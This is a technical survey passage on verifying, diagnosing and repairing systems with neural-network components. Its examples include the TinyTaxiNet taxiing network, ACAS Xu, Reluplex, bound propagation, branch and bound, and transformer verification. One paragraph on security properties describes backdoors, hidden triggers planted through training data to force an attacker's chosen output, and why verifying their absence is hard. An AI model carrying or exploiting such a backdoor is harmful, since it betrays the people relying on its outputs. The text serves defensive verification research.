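# Verification, Automated Diagnosis and Repair of Systems with Machine-Learning Components

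## Systems with learned components, and what it means to verify, diagnose and repair them

Most software consists of instructions that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, a programmer instead picks a general mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a training program sets those numbers by working through examples. Engineers now build such functions into systems that otherwise consist of ordinary code. A learned component is a part of a system that got its behaviour from training on data.

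Engineers have to verify these systems (show that they do what they should), diagnose them when they fail, and repair them. Methods for doing all three with hand-written code have been developed over decades, and the rules for certifying aircraft software are based on those methods. A regulator certifies a product when it accepts, on documented evidence, that the product is safe enough to operate. The methods for learned components are much newer, and it is far from clear how many of them a regulator would accept.

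### Two example systems

Researchers often study the same small aircraft system. A camera on the wing photographs the runway while the aircraft taxis. Code crops each image, turns it grey and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels, which leaves 128 numbers. A neural network called TinyTaxiNet uses these to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its nose points away from the runway's direction. A steering law multiplies the two estimates by −0.74 and −0.44 respectively and adds the results to get the steering angle. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) considers an aircraft that rolls at 5 metres per second and starts anywhere within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading. It must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for the next 16 seconds. The network is the only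 learned component, but the steering law has no other source of information, so a bad estimate makes correct control code steer the wrong way.

The other system is a language-model agent. A language model is a very large network that continues text, and an agent is such a model together with code that lets it use tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent Codex works. Ordinary code assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the surrounding code runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls until the model returns a final message. The model only produces text, and other software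 carries out every action. Because each result is added to the prompt, a mistake in an early round becomes part of the input to later rounds.

### What a network computes

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, and each of its neurons multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. Many networks use ReLU, the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear. As long as no neuron's sum changes sign, the whole network is one linear formula.

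Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three neurons:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the network computes the larger of its two inputs. Anyone can check that on paper. Bollig then keeps the structure and changes the weights:

y = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

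It is much harder to see what this one does. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so it looks like a decent approximation of the maximum, of the sort that training might produce.

### Specifications, tests and proofs

Verifying the second network requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the network should do. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a condition on the inputs and a condition that the output must meet whenever the inputs meet the first. Bollig's more general logic also lets the output condition refer to the inputs, which is necessary for specifying the maximum. Suppose the specification is that, for all inputs between 0 and 10, the output lies within 0.1 of the larger input.

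The inputs (3, 2) and (4, 9) both pass, but a test checks only the input it runs. At (10, 0), the second neuron's sum is −1, so its ReLU outputs zero and the network returns 10.853. This input is a counterexample, a concrete case on which the specification fails.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a specification holds for every input it covers. In practice, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, the programs that do this (verifiers) search for a counterexample and prove the specification by showing that none exists. With three neurons, there are at most eight combinations of active and inactive ReLUs to check, and each additional neuron can double that number.

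A verifier can return "proved" or a counterexample, and the definition in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also allows "inconclusive". *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the two standard measures of a verifier's quality. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it proves every true property, given enough time. A program that always returned "inconclusive" would be sound but useless. Soundness is still the property a safety argument cannot do without, because a program that always returned "proved" would be complete but dangerous.

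The most studied property is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x₀, such as a photograph of a stop sign, if it gives the same answer for every input within a small distance ε of x₀.

A specification can also concern a whole system. "The aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centreline" is a statement about positions on a runway, but TinyTaxiNet outputs only estimates, so a proof about the network alone does not establish that the aircraft meets the specification. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the general point that components that each meet their specification can still interact in ways that defeat the design. Such failures have a long history in operating systems and databases.

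### Failures, faults and repairs

A failure is an event in which a system visibly departs from its required behavior, and a fault is the cause of that failure within the system or its development. If an aircraft leaves the runway because the training images included no wet runways, leaving the runway is the failure and the lack of wet-runway images is the fault.

These words become less precise when applied to learned components. Every trained network gets some inputs wrong. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (ML Certification Workgroup, 2021) treats these errors as a normal result of statistical learning and reserves "fault" for a human action or choice during development that could affect safety, such as starting training with all weights at zero. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) counts the wrong predictions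 themselves as faults, but a fault in this sense may not affect safety. For example, TinyTaxiNet might misjudge the position by half a metre in a single frame and the steering law might absorb the error. A method that removes many wrong predictions has therefore not necessarily made the aircraft safer.

Fault localisation is finding which part of a program, network or run caused a failure. Repair is changing something so that the known failure no longer occurs. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a network that learns poorly. Localisation identifies the loss function, the formula that scores the network's errors during training, as unsuitable for the task, and repair replaces it with a suitable one. This repair changes the training program, while other methods instead adjust the weights of the trained network.

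Bollig's second network shows what can go wrong with that. Lowering its last weight from 0.97 to 0.887 repairs the counterexample at (10, 0), where the output is now 9.998. But at (10, 5) the output drops from 10.004 to 9.576, well outside the tolerance. This is a regression, an input handled correctly before a repair and wrongly after it. You and colleagues measure regressions as the probability that the repaired model is wrong on an input, given that the old model was right. They point out that a more accurate model can still do harm this way. For example, doctors who have learned where a diagnostic program tends to err will not expect its new errors.

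### Where a fault can lie

A programmer debugging ordinary software looks mostly at the code. Kim and colleagues note that a learned component's behaviour also depends on its data, structure, training settings and underlying software framework. In a whole system, there are six places to look for a fault: the training data, the training program, the weights, the surrounding code, the numerical environment and the specification.

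Training data can lack whole types of situations or carry wrong labels. The training program can have a wrong learning rate, a missing layer or faulty preprocessing; Kim and colleagues list sixteen such fault types. This program is easy to overlook because it is not part of the finished product. Weights can be bad in one layer or a few neurons, and many of the repair methods that You and colleagues compare assume this.

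The code around a model can fail while the model itself is unchanged. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a case from spring 2026. Engineers wanted the company's programming agent to clear old reasoning from its history once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the code cleared it again on every later turn, and users found the agent forgetful and repetitive.

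The numerical environment is the hardware, compiler and number format used for the arithmetic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in which some operations ran in 16-bit precision and others in 32-bit. The operations gave different results for which next word was most probable, and the system sometimes dropped that word altogether. Such differences complicate verification, because a proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the rounded version that runs on a chip.

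Faults are hardest to find in the specification, because every other check assumes that the specification is correct. The *White Paper* uses the word "pedestrian" as an example. A dictionary defines it as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" captures the intent, but then someone has to define a person in terms of pixels. A detector could satisfy the dictionary definition in every case, and so pass verification, but still miss a wheelchair user.

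### Why ordinary methods do not carry over

Developers usually gain confidence in critical software by linking each requirement to the code that implements it. At its strictest level, DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires them to trace every system requirement down to source code and tests, and every piece of source code back up to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts against them even if it works. The number −0.74 in the steering law is easy to trace to a requirement because it is there to bring the aircraft back to the centreline. An individual weight in TinyTaxiNet can't be traced this way, since training set its value and no requirement mentions it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) quotes a report on machine learning in aviation that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

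Neural networks are untraceable because they spread what they have learned over weights that have no individual meaning. Zietsman partly blames randomness, because a language model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently each time. That is a real difficulty for agents, but it cannot be the root of the problem, since TinyTaxiNet gives the same estimate for the same 128 numbers every time and its weights are just as untraceable. Learning from data is not enough to make a system untraceable either. The *White Paper* observes that a decision tree, which is also trained, shows each decision from root to leaf, and that developers can turn those decisions into detailed requirements.

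The break affects engineering work as well as paperwork. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) describes the V-model, the standard scheme in which engineers refine requirements step by step and then check and integrate the parts in the reverse order, often across several suppliers. Each step relies on a precise statement from the one before. The supplier of a trained camera network can usually offer its accuracy on a test set, which is an average, but the team designing the steering needs to know how the network performs in the worst case.

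Testing is difficult for a different reason. Nobody has written down the correct output for most inputs. Bollig notes that an image classifier is presumably correct when it labels dogs as dogs, but that defining mathematically which pictures show a dog is extremely hard, and anyone who managed it would probably not need a network. This explains much of the appeal of local robustness, which compares the network's outputs on inputs near x₀ with its output on x₀, so only x₀ needs a label. However, a robustness proof covers only small neighbourhoods of known images, so it does not establish how the network will behave on an image of an unfamiliar runway.

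Testers of ordinary code handle large input spaces by grouping inputs that the program treats alike and testing one from each group. According to the *White Paper*, it is not clear how to define such groups for a neural network, so tests cover only an infinitesimal part of the input space. Even if each of TinyTaxiNet's pixels had only 256 possible shades of grey, there would be more than 10³⁰⁸ possible images. The workgroup concludes that the training data must count as part of the specification and meet the same standards of completeness and consistency. That seems right, but the difficulty then becomes showing that the data represent the world.

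Networks are hard to repair because one weight affects many behaviours. A programmer can change one function in well-structured code and argue that the rest is unaffected, but nearly every weight in a network affects nearly every output, as the regression at (10, 5) showed on a small scale. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which individual weights are critical to the OLMo language models. A weight's size is a poor guide to whether it is critical, since zeroing the largest weights in another model, Gemma-2-9B, did no harm. Retraining from scratch is not a reliable fix either. Kim and colleagues point out that it can give a different result each time, which makes a fault hard even to reproduce.

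### Kinds of evidence

A proof can show whether a property holds for every input it covers, within a mathematical model of the system. For the taxiing aircraft, that model has to include a stand-in for the camera, because no formula gives the camera image for a position on the runway. Akinwande and colleagues train a generative network as the stand-in and state that their guarantees hold for the system that includes it. No formal result connects the network to a real camera.

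Statistical guarantees concern how often something goes wrong. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) replaces the taxiing network's single position estimate with a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses. The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same distribution as the images used for calibration, so it could fail if it snowed and none of the calibration images showed snow.

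Competitions and experiments show which tools work, on what problems and with what resources. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark built on an aircraft-taxiing network. In *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation*, Prince, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) tested a newer camera system on 60 simulated trajectories and found a median sideways error of 7 centimetres. This accuracy is impressive, but the simulations covered only one airport, and a safety argument depends far more on the worst trajectory than on the median one.

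Observing deployed systems shows what breaks in practice, including faults that nobody thought to test for, but only when someone notices the problem. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not at first reproduce what users were reporting. Certification rules set out what an applicant must demonstrate, but not whether current methods can demonstrate it. The most direct evidence on that question comes from case reports by engineering teams that tried to meet the rules with a real product.

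## Proving properties of a single neural network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its neural networks are the classic test case for verifiers. The system receives sensor data about a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which lets the unmanned aircraft keep its course, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. They later trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

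In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that prototypes of these networks behave as intended. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft), 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and one output score per advisory. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score. Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also gives advice for the situations between those tested, and no number of simulations can cover them all.

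Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties, some for a single network and some for nearly all of them. Six held on every network they tried. Two of the six require that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead. The Reluplex verifier proved both for 42 networks in about 11 hours altogether. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and timed out on the other four. It also timed out on a property that rules out strong turns at large vertical separation, which was tested on only one network.

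The remaining two properties failed. For one, the search found a counterexample in which the network's advice contradicted the lookup table, a real fault that called for retraining. The other property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and slow, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the mistake was in the specification. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory and may therefore keep advising a turn after they have already advised one.

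### Why the problem is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Given the right evidence, it is quick to confirm that a counterexample exists, but a method that could decide the question quickly for every network would also give fast methods for many other problems for which no fast method is known.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. For example, the condition "a or b or c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, becomes the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A network can compute one such formula for each condition in a puzzle and output their sum. With n conditions, the output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that checks whether the output can reach n also determines whether the puzzle can be solved.

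However, a network also accepts fractions as inputs. Katz and colleagues added a small circuit that was supposed to force every input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that it also allows an input of ½. Their replacement computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The original proof also used the counterexample itself as evidence for a "yes" answer, but nobody had shown that its digits would fit in a reasonable space. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which neurons are active. Given that list, the network is one linear formula, and linear programming (optimising a linear formula under linear constraints) can quickly check whether a counterexample exists.

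The theorem still holds, and the corrected proof shows that the difficulty comes from having to decide whether each neuron is active or inactive. Verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, but without that limit it is hard even for networks with a single layer.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, verification can be hard even without finely tuned weights. No sound and complete verifier is fast on average for every network once random noise is added to all its weights. This result still concerns the worst choice of network before the noise is added. Trained networks can be much easier to verify, and the ACAS Xu networks were. Reluplex never had to nest its case distinctions anywhere near 300 deep. In the search that exposed the contradiction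 with the lookup table, for example, the deepest nesting was 69.

### Handing the problem to a solver

The obvious approach is to describe the network to a general-purpose logic solver as a list of either-or statements, one for each neuron. For a network with 300 neurons, the solver must work through 2³⁰⁰ combinations in the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested four such solvers on eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Two solvers solved none of the questions, and the other two solved two each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per question.

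Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by postponing decisions about whether each neuron is active or inactive. It represents each neuron by two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. In the paper's example, Reluplex checks whether the output of a tiny network that returns its input unchanged can lie between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every variable at zero and raises the network's output to 0.5. This requires a hidden neuron to output 0.5 while its incoming sum is still zero, so Reluplex raises the sum, and then the network's input, to 0.5. These values satisfy all the constraints, so it has found a solution without deciding in advance which neurons are active. Reluplex splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after correcting the same neuron five times.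 On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often determined the state of all the others.

Another encoding uses mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how it works:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the specification is that y never exceeds 2.5. Call the sum going into a neuron z. For both neurons, z lies between −2 and 2. The encoding introduces a switch a, which is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities for each neuron:

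h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

The constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0, which is exactly what ReLU does. An off-the-shelf solver can then search for values that make y greater than 2.5.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, refined this encoding until it ran two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex and could handle image classifiers with over 100,000 ReLUs. The worst case is still exponential, but they avoided most of it because many neurons are stable in a small neighbourhood of one image. A stable neuron's sum cannot change sign there, so the neuron needs no switch. When they computed the neurons' limits for all possible images instead of the neighbourhood, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. Network size is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is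 to verify. The number of unstable neurons matters more, and it grows with the region that the specification covers.

### Bounding the output

A verifier can often prove that y stays below 2.5 without computing the exact maximum of y. Any upper bound below 2.5 is enough. Bound propagation computes such bounds layer by layer.

In its simplest form, it gives each neuron an interval. Both sums in the example lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound on y is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the interval method adds the two neurons' maxima as if both could occur together. In fact, h₁ reaches 2 only at x₂ = 1, and h₂ only at x₂ = −1.

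Linear relaxation keeps track of this dependence. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. (The same line appears if the switch a in the integer encoding may take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits on h then gives 2h ≤ z + 2.) Applying the line to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

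The x₂ terms cancel and the limit drops from 4 to 3.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this calculation into a general algorithm called CROWN. It bounds every neuron's output between two straight lines, then works backward from the network's output. To find an upper limit, it replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs are left. The result is a linear formula whose largest value on the input region has a closed form. CROWN also works for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which the ReLU encodings cannot express exactly. It could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, while Reluplex could take hours for 300.

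For an unstable ReLU, any lower line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid. In the example, setting α = 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, while α = 0 gives the correct minimum, y ≥ 0. A verifier can adjust α for every neuron by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks. Every intermediate setting gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any point.

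### Splitting into cases

The limit of 3 is still too weak, and no better choice of lines will bring the upper limit below it. Branch and bound now splits the problem. If the first neuron is inactive, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂, which is at most 2. That settles the case without looking any further at the second neuron. If the first neuron is active, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and the relaxation of the second neuron gives

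y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3

This is not enough to prove the specification, so the verifier splits again. With both neurons active, y = 2x₁, and with only the first active, y = x₁ + x₂. Both are at most 2. The verifier has therefore proved the specification with three cases, one fewer than listing every combination would have taken. The input (1, 0) gives y = 2, so 2 is the true maximum.

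Settling a case early with a bound saves only one case out of four in the two-neuron network, but in a large network it can remove millions of combinations. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that Reluplex and a similar solver called Planet both do branch and bound, although their inventors had described them in terms of logic solvers. Any such method has to choose which case to take next, how to split it and how to bound it. On the two-neuron network, Reluplex would start from a bound of 4 because it uses the flat limit h ≤ 2, while Planet would start from 3 because it uses the slanted line. Bunel and colleagues combined better choices for these steps and made verification faster by almost two orders of magnitude.

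### Why graphics processors won

For several years, most verifiers of this kind used linear programming to bound each case. Linear programming gives tight bounds and easily handles the conditions that splitting adds, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, but it is hard to run in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). CROWN consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs are built for, but it had no way to use those conditions.

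Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include them. Take the case in which both neurons are active, and suppose the aim is a lower limit on y. Here y = 2x₁, and looking only at the range of x₁ gives −2. But both sums are known to be non-negative, so subtracting a non-negative multiple of either can only lower the result:

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂)

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, all the terms cancel and the bound is 0, which is correct. Any non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune the β and α values together. When the bounds on the intermediate neurons are fixed, the best β and α values give exactly the same bound as linear programming. The new method can also tune those intermediate bounds, and the result is then often tighter than linear programming's.

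A comparison on small image classifiers shows the effect. On one classifier, a verifier based on linear programming examined about 1,000 branches per problem, took 2,368 seconds on average and timed out on 36% of the problems. The new method examined about 208,000 branches in 118 seconds and timed out on 3%. The linear-programming verifier therefore spent over two seconds per branch, while the new method spent about half a millisecond. Some of this difference comes from running on a GPU instead of an ordinary processor, but being able to use a GPU is itself an advantage of the new method.

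Semidefinite programming can bound a network more tightly than linear functions can, but it took two to three hours per property on a GPU. On a network for handwritten digits, it verified 43.4% of the test images, while Wang and colleagues verified 70.5%, taking 21 seconds per image.

Their algorithm became the core of the verifier α,β-CROWN, which came first in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, where ten of the thirteen tools ran on machines with GPUs. α,β-CROWN still uses an older approach, mixed-integer solving, for some smaller networks.

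### Computing the whole set of outputs

Other verifiers compute, layer by layer, a geometric shape that contains every value the neurons can take. One such shape is the zonotope, the set of points reached from a centre by adding several fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. Zonotopes suit networks because a linear layer maps a zonotope exactly onto another zonotope.

At an unstable ReLU, the zonotope has to grow. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) derives the standard step, which encloses the bent graph of ReLU in a parallelogram. In the two-neuron network the parallelogram lies between the lines z/2 and z/2 + 1, and a fresh variable e₁ or e₂, between −1 and 1, records where in that band the output falls:

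h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + ½ + ½e₁, h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ½ + ½e₂

Adding these gives y = x₁ + 1 + ½e₁ + ½e₂, so y lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is as good as the linear relaxation's. The lower limit is worse because the two sides of a parallelogram must have the same slope. It allows negative values, which y can never take.

A star set resembles a zonotope but also carries linear constraints on how far one may move in each direction. It can therefore describe "both neurons active" exactly, by adding x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. The verifier *NNV* uses star sets. Its exact mode splits the set in two wherever a neuron could be either active or inactive, which gives four pieces for the two-neuron network. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) puts the worst case for one layer at 2ᴺ pieces for an image with N pixels, so it also offers an approximate mode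 that keeps a single piece. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that on the ACAS Xu networks, the exact mode was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex and the approximate mode about 118 times faster.

Exact sets can also be used to find every input that violates a property, whereas branch and bound can stop at the first counterexample. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) notes that NNV can construct this complete set. If the specification for the two-neuron network were y ≤ 1.5, the piece with both neurons active would violate it wherever x₁ exceeds 0.75. An engineer can learn much more from such a region than from a single counterexample.

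### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) describes the main training methods. Adversarial training searches for a harmful small change to each training image and teaches the network to classify the changed image correctly. This often makes the network more robust but does not prove that it is robust. Certified training instead propagates bounds through the network and favors weights for which those bounds guarantee the right answer.

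This lowers accuracy on ordinary, unaltered inputs, as *RNN-Guard* (2023) reports for certified training in general. The two-neuron network illustrates one possible reason. Its interval bound is 4 although its output never exceeds 2, so training that penalises the bound shrinks the weights to prevent outputs that cannot occur. Newer methods support this explanation. SABR computes bounds only on small, carefully chosen parts of the neighbourhood, and Das and colleagues report that this improves both ordinary and certified accuracy. TAPS trains with estimates that are not sound, which is harmless as long as a sound verifier checks the finished network.

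Tighter bounds will not make every input provably robust, because some networks are fragile. Wang and colleagues tested a small, adversarially trained classifier of colour photographs, allowing each pixel to change by at most 2/255 of its range, which people can hardly see. The verifier proved that 44% of 200 test images were classified correctly and would remain so under any such change. Another 50% were either misclassified from the start or misclassified after an attack, so a perfect verifier could have added only six percentage points. Any further gain would require a better network.

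### Transformers

Language models are transformers, a family of networks that are harder to bound. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, then apply a smooth function called softmax. The network is therefore not piecewise linear, so fixing which neurons are active no longer reduces it to a linear formula. Verifiers can still bound each operation, but every bound adds some error, and the errors build up through the layers.

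Most work therefore gives up completeness. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies language models with zonotopes, enclosing each nonlinear step in a linear approximation plus a bounded error. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) and *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) try to reduce that error with bounding methods designed for transformers.

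*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words). The aim is to prove that the most probable next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method proved this for 20 of 50 samples.

This modest figure relies on bounds that include a safety factor, which the researchers chose by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples, but the tests revealed some unsound results. With a factor of 2, none remained in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a much smaller model. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the method is sound.

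GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. The property concerns only one token after one prompt, while an agent such as Codex produces thousands of tokens over many rounds. Small changes to the internal numbers also do not correspond to changes in wording, since replacing a word with a synonym changes those numbers by a large amount. No method described here comes close to proving that a language-model agent will carry out a task safely.

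### What local robustness leaves out

Much of this progress concerns local robustness, and a robust answer can still be wrong. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a verifier may well prove that it makes the same mistake on every similar image. In a test set, known labels reveal such mistakes, but a system in operation has no labels to check against.

A failed robustness check near a decision boundary may not be a fault. ACAS Xu has to switch from "clear of conflict" to a turn at some distance from the intruder, so two almost identical situations on either side of that boundary should get different advisories. Katz and colleagues tested robustness at five arbitrary points on one network. At one point, robustness held for a radius of 0.025 but failed for 0.05, and they concluded that engineers would have to set acceptable thresholds for each point individually. Proofs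 also took much longer as the radius grew. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1.

Global robustness avoids the choice of points by requiring that any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space, produce similar scores. To check it, Katz and colleagues placed two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of neurons. The check also has to cover the whole input space instead of a small neighbourhood in which most neurons are stable. They succeeded only on small networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) develops a set-based method for the same problem. Until 2026, the competition's standard file format could not express a property that compares two runs of one network.

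A proof covers only the definition of "small change" it uses. The usual definition lets every pixel vary a little, but Das and colleagues list others, including arbitrary changes to a few pixels, a patch placed anywhere on the image, and rotations or changes in contrast. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels completely, so a proof that uses the usual definition does not cover it.

The ACAS Xu properties are much closer to what a safety engineer wants. "If the intruder is straight ahead, never advise clear of conflict" describes correct behaviour over a whole region of inputs, and someone who knows aviation can judge whether it is right. Such properties can be stated because the five inputs are quantities like distance and speed, rather than pixels as in TinyTaxiNet.

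Some useful properties, such as monotonicity, need no such definition. A credit-scoring network is monotonic in income if the score never falls when the applicant's income rises. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that checking monotonicity in a ReLU network is as hard as checking that its output stays within an interval, and that existing verifiers can do it without modification. Backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted through the training data to make the network give an attacker's chosen answer, are harder to rule out. A verifier has to show that every possible trigger fails on at least one input. Wurm proves that this problem lies one level of complexity above checking robustness, so under standard assumptions it can't be solved with a manageable number of robustness checks.

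All these proofs also assume that the weights are fixed. But radiation can flip a bit in an aircraft computer's memory and change a weight after verification. Proving that a network stays safe under such faults requires treating the weights as unknowns along with the inputs, so each neuron multiplies one unknown by another. Wurm shows that this makes verification harder still, even for a network without ReLUs.

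## Proving properties of the whole system around a network

Each ACAS Xu proof concerns a single piece of advice. A proof that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead shows that it will advise a turn, but not that the turn will come early enough or that the advice a second later will not undo it. Proving either of those requires a model of how both aircraft move.

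In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) built such a model with assumptions that make collisions easier to avoid. The sensors are perfect, the unmanned aircraft follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and counts as a near collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Even under these conditions, the search usually found near collisions in less than a minute. In one of them, the unmanned aircraft is already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turns it back into that path. In another, the advice flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder wraps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction,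 but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reached the networks, which left a finite number of inputs to try. The search works backwards from each group of collision states. It computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and discards the cases in which the networks would have given different advice. It repeats this until no cases are left or a path leads back to a permitted starting position. Bak and Tran then replayed such paths without the rounding to confirm that the near collisions were real.

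They did obtain a safety proof for fast unmanned aircraft, flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covers only the system with rounding. They suggest that building the rounding into the product could make certification easier, since the controller would then behave like a large lookup table. The design began with a similar table, but the new one would not need 2 gigabytes of storage.

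Random simulation would have missed most of these problems. When the vertical separation was also shrinking, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 0.07 near collisions on average, so most batches produced none.

### Following the loop step by step

Engineers call the physical system that a controller acts on the plant. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the state after one time step as

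x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here F(x) describes how the plant moves by itself, u(x) is the network's output, B determines how that output acts on the plant, ε is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and δ is the step length. Closed-loop reachability applies this formula to a set of starting states. It computes the network's possible outputs, uses them to find every possible next state, and repeats this for as many steps as the specification covers.

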